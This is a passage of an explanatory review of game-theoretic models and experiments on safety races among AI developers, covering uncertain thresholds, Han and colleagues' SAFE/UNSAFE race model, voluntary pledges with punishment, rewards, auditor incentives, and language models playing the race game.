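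| What the group knew | Average collected | Groups that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156 after the warning | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132 after the warning | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning raised contributions significantly. But with only ten groups in each version, the rise in success from 30% to 70% could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning collected the $132 that would have made them safe, even though that was just $22 per player. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was none.

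### How much testing is enough

An AI pact has at least two unknown thresholds, the number of firms that must test and the amount of testing each must do. Uncertainty about the first can keep firms from joining, as in the example with six firms, a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.4. If four members are known to be needed and three have joined, the next firm gains 0.4 by joining, at a cost of 0.1. But if the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to six, each new member reduces its own expected loss by only one sixth of 0.4, or 0.067, which is less than the cost of joining. No firm joins, and each gets 0.6 instead of the 0.9 it would get if all six joined.

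Better evidence could make the pact stable even if the threshold remained uncertain. If research narrowed the threshold to three, four or five members, each equally likely, the third, fourth and fifth members would each have an expected gain of 0.133 from joining, which is more than the cost. A pact of five would then be stable. With these numbers, the gain from joining exceeds the cost only if there are fewer than four equally likely thresholds.

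Deciding how long to test raises the same difficulty. If companies knew that the 20 business days of testing in the European code of practice would prevent a disaster and 19 would not, each would have a strong reason to complete the last day. Without that knowledge, a firm bears the full cost of another day of testing for a small and uncertain benefit to itself.

Agreeing on a target doesn't by itself prevent free-riding when the threshold is uncertain. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment proposed 166 chips on average and pledged almost as many, but contributed 77. Many had made their proposals to encourage others to contribute. A pact that requires 20 days of testing gives companies a common standard, but a company that doubts the 20th day matters still gains by stopping early. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that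 negotiators need a penalty more certain than the danger itself, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

Cheaper testing would also help. In their formula, halving the price of an expensive chip to €0.50 raises the tolerable range from about 16 chips to 33, though they did not test this prediction. The formula also implies that research on how much testing is enough may help a pact more than research on how bad a disaster would be, provided companies already expect the loss to be large. Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference in the 2012 experiment.

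AI companies may be in a worse position than the students, who all knew the same range. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups did worse in some experiments where even the probabilities were unknown, while other experiments showed no significant effect. For companies, the larger problem may be that they disagree about the threshold. Suppose three firms have joined a pact. A fourth firm that thinks three are enough sees no need for its own test, and one that thinks all six are needed may see no use in it. A firm that is sure of its estimate has a reason to join only if it puts the threshold at exactly four.

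## The evolutionary model of an AI race and the experiments that test it

The players in LaCroix and Mohseni's model copy successful strategies but don't compete for a prize. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for a prize, which developers can win sooner by skipping precautions. Safe development survives in this model only if its payoff is high enough for others to copy it.

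### How the race works

Two developers race to complete *W* development steps, and each plays SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. A developer that plays SAFE takes precautions, at a cost *c*, and completes one step. A developer that plays UNSAFE skips them and completes *s* steps (*s* > 1), so it can finish in *W*/*s* rounds. The market also pays the two developers a total of *b* each round, split in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and if they finish together they split it.

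Skipping precautions can cause a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has gained. The probability of a disaster is *p*<sub>r</sub> for a developer that always plays UNSAFE, half that for one that plays it in half the rounds, and zero for one that never plays it. In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it.

These are the payoffs for a single round, not counting the prize or the risk of disaster. The numbers in brackets use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

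| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* (1) | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* (0.6) |
| **UNSAFE** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) (2.4) | *b*/2 (2) |

UNSAFE gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. Whether it gives a higher payoff over the whole race depends on the prize and the risk. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, so a developer that wins the whole prize in *W*/*s* rounds gets *sB*/*W* per round from it. The payoffs for developers that always make the same move are as follows.

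| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Always SAFE** | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Always UNSAFE** | (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)[*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] | (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)[*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] |

With a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps, a SAFE developer gets 51 per round against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer gets 152.4(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against a SAFE rival and 77(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) against an UNSAFE one.

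Han and colleagues also include a conditional strategy, which starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's previous move. This strategy helps little in a short race, because an always-UNSAFE rival gains half a step in the first round. The conditional developer then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, so the rival takes the whole prize.

In the full model, an UNSAFE developer may be found out and lose that round's market income. The examples here leave out this risk, which hardly matters in a short race because the income is at most 4 per round, while the prize is worth up to 150.

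### How a strategy spreads by imitation

The model has a population of 100 developers, who race against one another in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. The probability that it does so is

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(difference)</sup>)

where the difference is how much more the other developer gets, and *β* is how strongly payoffs influence copying. With *β* = 0.1, a developer copies an equally successful one half the time and one whose payoff is 10 higher 73% of the time. Very occasionally, a developer also tries a strategy at random.

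These random trials are so rare that one strategy takes over the whole population before the next trial. The long-run result therefore depends on the *fixation probability*, the chance that a strategy used by a single developer spreads to everyone. Safety prevails if a lone SAFE developer is more likely to convert an UNSAFE population than a lone UNSAFE developer is to convert a SAFE one. In a large population, this happens when SAFE is the *risk-dominant strategy*, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy.

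### Two boundaries and three zones

When the race is short and the prize is large, *b* and *c* are small enough to ignore. If everyone plays SAFE, each developer gets *B*/(2*W*) per round. If everyone plays UNSAFE, each gets (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*sB*/(2*W*). Developers as a group therefore do better with SAFE when (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s* is less than 1, which means

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/*s*

Imitation sets a stricter condition. Against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy, SAFE pays half of *B*/(2*W*) + 0. UNSAFE pays half of (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)), and the expression in the second bracket adds up to 3*sB*/(2*W*). SAFE is therefore risk-dominant when (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)3*s* is less than 1, which means

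*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

With *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers would do better if they all played SAFE but imitation leads them to play UNSAFE. In the compliance zone, above 78%, SAFE is better for developers and also prevails. In the innovation zone, below 33%, UNSAFE is better for developers and prevails.

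The next table gives an UNSAFE developer's payoff at four levels of risk. A SAFE developer's payoffs are always 51 and 0.6. The last column shows how common SAFE must be before copying favours it.

| Risk of disaster | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Zone | SAFE spreads once it is used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 122 | 62 | Innovation | – |
| 60% | 61 | 31 | Dilemma | – |
| 70% | 46 | 23 | Dilemma | 81% |
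| 90% | 15 | 8 | Compliance | 17% |

Han and colleagues consider regulation unnecessary in the compliance zone, but safety may take a long time to prevail there. At a risk of 90%, a lone SAFE developer in an UNSAFE population gets 0.6 while the others get about 8, so they have little reason to copy it. By the model's formula, with *β* = 0.1, the lone SAFE developer has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of getting the other 99 to switch. Safety prevails in the long run only because a lone UNSAFE developer has practically no chance of getting a SAFE population to switch.

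The innovation zone is more controversial because risk-taking gives developers higher payoffs there in the model. At a risk of 20%, developers get 62 each if all play UNSAFE and 51 if all play SAFE. Han and colleagues conclude that rules against unsafe development would do harm in this zone and should apply only in the dilemma zone. Because regulators may not know which zone they are in, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds voluntary pledges to the model, with punishment only for developers who break them.

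This advice depends on whose payoffs count. Han and colleagues define social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes everyone else a disaster might harm. If a disaster also cost the public nine times the value of the prize, the lower boundary would fall from 33% to about 3%. The zone also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes the same prize worth 50% more when it is won in 67 rounds instead of 100. If developers cared only about their total payoff, they would do better with SAFE at any risk above about 1%.

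### More racers, shared disasters and longer races

When *N* developers race at once, the lower boundary stays the same but the upper one becomes

1 − 1/(*N* × *H*<sub>*N*</sub> × *s*)

where *H*<sub>*N*</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With *s* = 1.5, safety prevails only when the risk is above 88% with three developers, 94% with five and 95% with six. A single UNSAFE developer is enough to take the prize from all the SAFE ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

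Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster wipes out a SAFE rival's gains too. The boundaries for a short race stayed the same because a SAFE developer with an UNSAFE rival gets only 0.6 and has almost nothing to lose. Shared disasters could still matter in other settings, since a company with existing customers and income could lose a great deal in a disaster caused by a rival.

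In a very long race, the prize adds so little to each round that market income matters more. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no chance of being found out, if the risk is below 50%, developers do better when all of them play UNSAFE. But if the risk is above 25%, the conditional strategy is risk-dominant over always playing UNSAFE. Between 25% and 50%, imitation therefore makes developers more cautious than is best for them, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking.

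The conditional strategy works in a long race because a developer that plays UNSAFE then faces an UNSAFE rival for many rounds. Always playing SAFE, by comparison, is risk-dominant only above 64%. Whether the long or the short race fits AI better depends on whether one breakthrough would settle the contest. If companies are in the perpetual contest that Askell and colleagues describe, promises to be safe as long as rivals are safe have a better chance of working than they do in the short-race model.

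### The experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this race online. The experimenters recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played the head of a technology company in one race against another participant, with the single-round payoffs given above. A SAFE move advanced the company by 1 step and an UNSAFE move by 1.5. After each round, the players saw each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

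The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. Winners and tied players then risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of this loss was the share of their moves that were UNSAFE multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

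Playing UNSAFE didn't shorten this race, which changes the boundaries between the zones. Two players who always chose SAFE could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose UNSAFE could expect 68(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) each. SAFE was therefore better for the pair at any maximum risk above 13%. With only these two strategies, SAFE was risk-dominant above 66%, so the three groups fell into the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones.

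The experimenters compared the results with an evolutionary model that had four strategies. Two never changed their move, and two copied the opponent's previous move after starting with either SAFE or UNSAFE. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives this model's predictions under its main settings. The observed figures are from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Predicted share of UNSAFE moves | Observed share |
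|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The model predicted that UNSAFE play would collapse between 60% and 90%, but it did not. The experimenters had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play SAFE more often at 90%, but the difference was close to zero (0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction). Participants' appetite for risk, measured by their choices among gambles before the race, did not predict how often they played UNSAFE.

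The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as the model predicted. People in this group played UNSAFE more often than those in the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the experimenters recruited the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. The differences in play were not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

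The result in the title comes from analyses the experimenters hadn't planned. The best predictor of an UNSAFE move was an UNSAFE move by the opponent in the previous round, after which the odds were about 2.4 times as high in one regression. A conditional strategy would produce this pattern. However, the experimenters had planned to use a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and in that type the association was weaker and not significant at the 5% level.

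The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker still. If both players had just chosen SAFE, being one step further behind raised the odds of an UNSAFE move by about 34%. This estimate was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the regression left out the player's first move. If the player had just chosen UNSAFE and the opponent SAFE, the estimated effect of being further behind was to lower the odds. The experiment therefore provides less support than the paper's title suggests for the idea that lagging companies take more risks.

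The evolutionary model fit the data better only after the experimenters made its players much less responsive to payoffs. They lowered *β* from 2 to 0.01, at which a player copies someone earning 10 points more only 52% of the time, and raised the rate of random switching. The adjusted model reproduces the small differences between groups. But players who copy almost at random will produce a mixture of SAFE and UNSAFE moves at any level of risk, so the better fit only weakly supports the model.

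The gap at 90% may also be partly due to the rule that only winners and tied players could suffer a disaster, which sometimes made it better to lose. Against an opponent who always played UNSAFE, a player who opened with SAFE and then copied the opponent would stay half a step behind and keep an average of 16.6 points. Playing UNSAFE from the start would lead to a tie worth only 6.8 points on average. At 90%, the model's players settle on opening with SAFE and then copying, but a real company that falls behind can still cause a disaster.

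### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of UNSAFE moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4 nano was at 54%, close to the 56% for people.

Pham and colleagues also give results by level of risk for five of the seven models, based on ten races for each figure.

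| Share of UNSAFE moves | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary model** | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| **GPT-5.4 nano** | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-5 nano** | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models played UNSAFE less often as the risk rose, but the change was much more gradual than the evolutionary model predicts. The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, playing UNSAFE almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall UNSAFE rate of 33% implies that it also played mostly SAFE at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts almost no SAFE moves.

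Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race played by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people, but about half of its play fitted none of the patterns.

The way Pham and colleagues described the task also affected play. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same rules in eight stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When the story was about a technology race, the model never played UNSAFE at any level of risk. In other stories, it played UNSAFE between zero and about a third of the time. The story made a difference only when P, rather than Q, stood for SAFE.

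This result may be weak evidence about strategy, because Qwen didn't follow the game well. In a related test, it correctly worked out the state of the race only 12.5% of the time and the final score 17.2%. Earlier, it had recalled the rules correctly in 97% of questions but calculated expected payoffs correctly in only 17%. In a separate comparison, its share of UNSAFE moves rose from 52% to 61% when it was given a card listing the immediate consequences of each move, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

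Instructions about character had much larger effects, including on more capable models. When Pham and colleagues told models that their company's executive was very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of UNSAFE moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an instruction in a prompt is not the same as a person's attitude.

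Other races had three, four or five players, and the evolutionary model suggests that UNSAFE play should increase with group size. GPT-5 nano's share of UNSAFE play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These results neither support nor refute the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

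### Whether copying describes a few firms that plan ahead

An obvious objection to the evolutionary model is that the frontier AI industry has a handful of companies that can think several moves ahead, rather than 100 developers copying one another. In *Evolutionary game theory*, a summary of this research, Han (2023) describes a population of 100 teams that includes both companies and nations, but doesn't defend the choice. His other papers contain two partial replies.

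Players who plan ahead would end up in much the same place as players who imitate others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* works out the Nash equilibria for its four strategies. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria have both players choosing UNSAFE in every round. At 90%, the only equilibrium has both players starting with SAFE and then copying each other. This matches the order in which strategies prevail by imitation, but players can still choose only from the same four strategies, while real companies have other options, such as signing a pact.

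The other reply is that the dilemma zone is larger when each race has several developers. But Han and colleagues still draw those developers from a population of 100. If the whole population is six firms racing in pairs, the same formulas give an upper boundary of 83% instead of 78%. With three firms it is about 90%, and with two firms safety never prevails. Copying spreads whichever strategy beats the other firms, even if everyone ends up worse off, and when there are only two firms, an UNSAFE one always beats a SAFE one.

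Two firms that plan ahead can both stay safe in some cases where imitation would lead them to play UNSAFE. If both play SAFE, neither gains by switching as long as *B*/(2*W*) is at least (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*sB*/*W*, which means that *p*<sub>r</sub> is at least 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 67%. When *p*<sub>r</sub> is between 67% and 78%, the firms are in an assurance game and could both stay safe if each trusted the other. Between 33% and 67%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and planning ahead alone doesn't help.

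If six firms in a single race all play SAFE, each gets only a sixth of the prize, so the condition becomes *p*<sub>r</sub> ≥ 1 − 1/(6*s*), or 89%. The dilemma zone runs from 33% to 89% for firms that plan ahead, compared with 33% to 95% for firms that copy. The objection is correct about how companies decide, but it changes the main prediction for a short race only slightly.

The model uses average payoffs, which already include losses from disasters, as if firms had watched many races. This matters more when disasters are rare, because six real firms may never have seen the kind that a pact is meant to prevent. Until one happens, a firm that skips precautions looks more successful, and firms that copy success would follow it however high the risk was. A firm that plans ahead could take the risk into account, but it would need to estimate *p*<sub>r</sub>, and Han acknowledges that the data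 for this are usually missing early in a technology's development.

Neither experiment settles whether firms copy one another in this way. The human participants each played a single race, so they could respond to their opponent but couldn't copy someone who had done better in another race. The language models played against copies of themselves. Both studies tested how players respond to the payoffs, and in both, their responses varied far more than the evolutionary model predicts. Han also co-wrote both studies, so independent tests would be useful.

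## Voluntary pledges with penalties for breaking them

In the race model, penalties for UNSAFE play help in the dilemma zone but do harm in the innovation zone. Han and colleagues add a pact meant to work in both, because developers can refuse it and the penalties apply only to those that sign it and then break it.

### How the pact works

Before the race, two developers each decide whether to pledge to play SAFE in every round. The pact takes effect only if both pledge. A developer that refuses can play UNSAFE without penalty. Pledging lowers a developer's payoff by *ε* per round, because it means giving up other options.

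The model has five kinds of developer.

| Kind of firm | Label | Pledges? | If both pledge | If there is no pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet member** | AS-in | Yes | SAFE, never punishes | UNSAFE |
| **Enforcer** | PS | Yes | SAFE, punishes cheats | UNSAFE |
| **Cheat** | AU-in | Yes | UNSAFE | UNSAFE |
| **Safe outsider** | AS-out | No | – | SAFE |
| **Open racer** | AU-out | No | – | UNSAFE |

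When an enforcer sees its partner cheat, it cuts the partner's speed by *s*<sub>β</sub> from the next round on and loses *s*<sub>α</sub> of its own speed. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), this punishment represents actions such as reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate.

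Han and colleagues use the same race as before, with 100 steps and a prize of 10,000. Punishment cuts a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the enforcer, by 0.3 in the low-loss case and by 1 in the high-loss case, which stops it completely. At a 60% risk of disaster, the model's formulas give these payoffs per round, before any deduction for pledging.

| Who meets | First firm gets | Second firm gets |
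|---|---|---|
| Two honest members | 51 | 51 |
| Open racer and any member | 31 | 31 |
| Cheat and quiet member | 61 | 0.6 |
| Cheat and enforcer, cheap punishment | 1.7 | 72 |
| Cheat and enforcer, costly punishment | 22 | −1 |

### Why refusing stops paying

In the race without a pact, a lone SAFE developer loses to everyone it meets. Pact members avoid this by playing UNSAFE against any firm that refuses to pledge. A lone enforcer among open racers therefore gets a payoff of 31, the same as they do. When two enforcers meet, each gets 51, so other firms start to copy them.

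Two members get the same payoff as any two SAFE developers, and two open racers get the same as any two UNSAFE ones. When the prize is large, developers therefore do better by pledging if the risk is above the lower boundary of the dilemma zone, which is 33% in the example. Below it, they do better without a pact and stop pledging, and nobody punishes them for it. The cost of pledging raises the boundary, to 47% if *ε* is 10 per round.

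Han and colleagues' simulations fit this reasoning. Open racers dominate in the innovation zone, and enforcers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. Safe outsiders dominate at higher risks, including in the compliance zone. The results are similar when payoffs have a weaker or stronger influence on copying.

A safe outsider does badly among members because they respond to its refusal by racing. At a risk of 60%, a member gets 61 by racing against a safe outsider, more than it would get against another member. A careful company that declined to sign for fear of exposing its secrets would be a safe outsider.

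### Leaving the punishment to others

Some members keep their pledges but leave it to others, the enforcers, to punish members who break theirs. This is *second-order free-riding*, because these members contribute to safety but not to enforcing the pledges. When nobody breaks a pledge, second-order free-riders and enforcers get the same payoff, so free-riders can replace enforcers by chance. Once too few enforcers remain to deter cheating, members do better by breaking their pledges.

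At a risk of 60%, cheating is no longer worthwhile when about 17% of a cheat's possible partners are enforcers if punishing is a small burden, or 25% if it is a large one. At a risk of 40%, the figures rise to 45% and 69%, because the lower risk discourages cheating less. With six firms meeting in random pairs and a small burden of punishing, one enforcer among a cheat's five rivals would be enough at 60% risk, and three at 40%.

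When punishing a cheat does the enforcer little harm, though, the enforcer does better than a member who stays quiet. The enforcer moves at 0.7 steps per round and the cheat at 0.5, so the enforcer wins the whole prize and gets 72, compared with 0.6 for the quiet member. When punishing does the enforcer more harm, the enforcer gets −1. Han and colleagues find that cheats can survive in this second case, and suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a possible remedy.

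The advantage of punishment that barely slows the enforcer also depends on the race having only two members. A third member that neither cheated nor punished would move at full speed while the enforcer and the cheat slowed each other down, and it would win. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to another. Han and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold with more players, but leave pacts among several firms to future work.

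An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't in the race. In a second version of the model, such an institution replaces the enforcers and slows cheats down itself. The results are similar to those with punishment by peers, but weaker in the dilemma zone when the institution cuts a cheat's speed by only 0.5, which leaves the cheat moving as fast as an honest firm.

Two later models also involve a third party in pledges. In *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), the third party organizes commitments between players choosing which technology to adopt, and can reward compliance or punish breaches. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) compares a strict pledge, which requires players to cooperate, with a flexible one, which lets them either cooperate or leave the game. A flexible testing pact might let a company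 withhold a model instead of testing it.

### Punishing cheats or punishing everyone

The alternative to a pact is to penalize every UNSAFE move, whether or not the firm has promised anything. In *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, Han, Santos and colleagues compare the two approaches with a race that has no penalties.

| | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
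|---|---|---|---|
| **No penalties** | UNSAFE prevails | UNSAFE prevails | SAFE prevails |
| **Penalties for all UNSAFE play** | SAFE can prevail | Less UNSAFE play | SAFE prevails |
| **Penalties only for broken pledges** | UNSAFE prevails | Much less UNSAFE play | SAFE prevails |

At a risk of 20%, for example, two firms that play UNSAFE get 62 each and two that play SAFE get 51 each. If punishing only slightly reduces the enforcer's own payoff and firms can't refuse to pledge, an enforcer gets 72 against an UNSAFE firm, which gets 1.7. Enforcers then spread until every firm gets 51, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. If firms can refuse, an enforcer gets 62 against a firm that refuses and plays UNSAFE but only 51 against another enforcer, so UNSAFE play continues.

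The pact also helps in the dilemma zone if punishing a firm lowers the punisher's own payoff. At 60%, a lone enforcer that punishes every UNSAFE firm gets −1 per round, and other firms are unlikely to copy it. A lone enforcer that instead races against firms that refuse to pledge gets 31 per round, the same as those firms.

Penalties may be less necessary when some firms have far more influence than others. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), individual and collective interests conflict significantly less when some developers have far more connections than others. The frontier industry may have too few firms for this effect to matter much.

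### Rewards instead of penalties

A firm can also help a careful rival instead of slowing down a reckless one, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. In the 2020 model, which has no pledges, a rewarder always plays SAFE and raises a SAFE partner's speed by *s*<sub>β</sub>, at a cost of *s*<sub>α</sub> to its own. Han and colleagues find that rewarders beat UNSAFE firms in the long run when

*p*<sub>r</sub> > 1 − (1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub>)/(3*s*)

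Rewards therefore help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow down the giver. If a reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, the boundary falls from 78% to 44%. But rewarders remain rare, because SAFE firms that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it. Rewarders mainly make it easier for ordinary SAFE firms to replace UNSAFE ones.

Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If it slows both by 1, the boundary falls to 60%. If it stops both completely, the boundary falls to 33% and the dilemma zone disappears. In most of Han and colleagues' simulations of the dilemma zone, punishment reduces UNSAFE play at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when they take a lot from the giver but benefit the recipient even more.

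Rewards work better than penalties in the innovation zone, where they leave UNSAFE play unchanged. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. In AI, a reward that makes developers faster could be dangerous if it also speeds up work on capabilities that nobody can yet test adequately.

### Giving auditors a reason to look

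Penalties require someone to detect who has broken the pledge. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies a *regulatory market*, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check their compliance. Unlike the pact, this scheme is compulsory.

Each private regulator, or auditor, is either thorough or lax. A thorough auditor has extra costs of 1 and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax one never does. Companies see how thorough their auditor is before deciding whether to be safe. The government can either pay auditors a *bounty* of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies or offer a *vigilant incentive*, paying every auditor 1.2 but taking the money back from any auditor that misses an unsafe company.

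| What companies do | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because a thorough auditor deters its companies from cheating, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty, however large. In the simulations with bounties, auditors become lax and companies stay unsafe throughout the dilemma zone. Under the vigilant incentive, many but not all auditors in that zone are thorough. If companies stay safe for a while regardless of how they are audited, a lax auditor gets 1.2 and a thorough one gets 0.2, so auditors become complacent and unsafe conduct returns.

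Bova and colleagues also consider a government that does all the checking itself with the same 60% success rate. This government eliminates unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone but punishes much more risk-taking outside it. The comparison favours the market partly because Bova and colleagues assume that the government always discovers afterwards which unsafe companies an auditor missed. If the risk is a rare disaster, a real government might discover this only when one happened.

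How auditors are paid could also bias them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may want repeat business. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will be lenient. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, developers and regulators, likewise finds that regulators' incentives matter.

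Larger fines don't necessarily reduce cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies a result known as the paradox of penalties to AI oversight. Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a firm and an auditor decides how often to check. With a fine of 20, the firm is indifferent between cheating and complying when the auditor checks 50% of the time. With a fine of 100, that rate falls to 10%. If a check costs the auditor 1 and catching a cheat earns it 5, the auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when 20% of firms cheat, whatever the fine. In equilibrium, the larger fine therefore leads to fewer checks and the same amount of cheating. Other researchers have questioned whether this holds with repeated play or more players.

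### Whether cheats would be caught and punished

In the pact model, an enforcer notices cheating after one round. Discovery could take much longer in practice, but the pact could still deter cheating. When punishment requires little sacrifice and the risk is 40%, cheating benefits the cheater only if it stays hidden for about 40 of the 67 rounds that an unpunished cheat needs to finish. At a risk of 60%, it has to stay hidden for about 60 rounds.

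However, a slowdown is useless as a penalty if a company skips a test and its rivals find out only after its model has captured the market. They would then need a penalty that took back some of the gains. Journalists might uncover cheating sooner. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models media investigations as a form of "soft" regulation, though investigators also need a reason to do the work well. Bova and colleagues suggest letting private auditors enforce voluntary pacts as well as government targets, since members would take a pledge more seriously if they expected auditors to detect breaches.

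The size of the penalty is harder to defend. It cuts a cheat's speed by two thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5, and a company is unlikely to slow a rival that much by criticizing it publicly or refusing to collaborate. Han and colleagues propose legal contracts for enforcement and expect that a global race would need an international institution. Courts may also punish some breaches without a contract. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that industry practices that began as voluntary commitments can become the standard in negligence suits. Such suits normally come after someone has been harmed.

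Without real penalties, the pact consists of quiet members and cheats, and when the risk is 60%, a cheat's payoff is 61 while an honest firm's is 0.6. A pledge that is only "morally binding", as the White House accord of September 2026 was described, is close to a pact without penalties unless its auditors' findings have consequences. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models users and developers, also finds that unsafe developers can persist or even dominate when institutional punishment is weak.

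No experiment has yet tested the pact in this race. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which commitments increased cooperation, but in those games cooperation was always the better outcome for the group. Players had no pledge to sign in either *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* or the study by Pham and colleagues.

### When outsiders can endanger everyone

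The claim that a pact avoids over-regulation also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In Han and colleagues' model, only the firm that took the risk loses anything. The 2020 study's justification is that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone collectively, but the model leaves out users' losses too. Pham and colleagues keep the assumption that only the risk-taker loses in their 2026 race models, including those with more than two firms.

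If the public is at risk, the pact permits racing that society would want to stop. Because developers can refuse, it lets them race whenever the risk is below 33%, where racing is better for them. With the public harm assumed earlier, nine times the value of the prize, racing is harmful to society at any risk above about 3%.

If a disaster at one firm would also harm other developers, rivals have more reason to sign a pact, but they may still choose to race. Suppose six firms race in three pairs, and a disaster at any firm would wipe out all six. Each firm faces its rival's risk as well as its own, so a pair prefers a pact when the risk at each firm is above 19%. The threshold would be 34% if each faced only its own risk. But the pair ignores the danger it poses to the other four firms. At a risk of 10%, if those four are safe, each firm in the pair can expect 62 by racing and 51 by signing.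 If all three pairs race, each firm can expect only 41. A single pact covering the whole industry would benefit all six at any risk above 7%, so between 7% and 19%, pairs won't sign pacts of their own even though an industry-wide one would be worthwhile.

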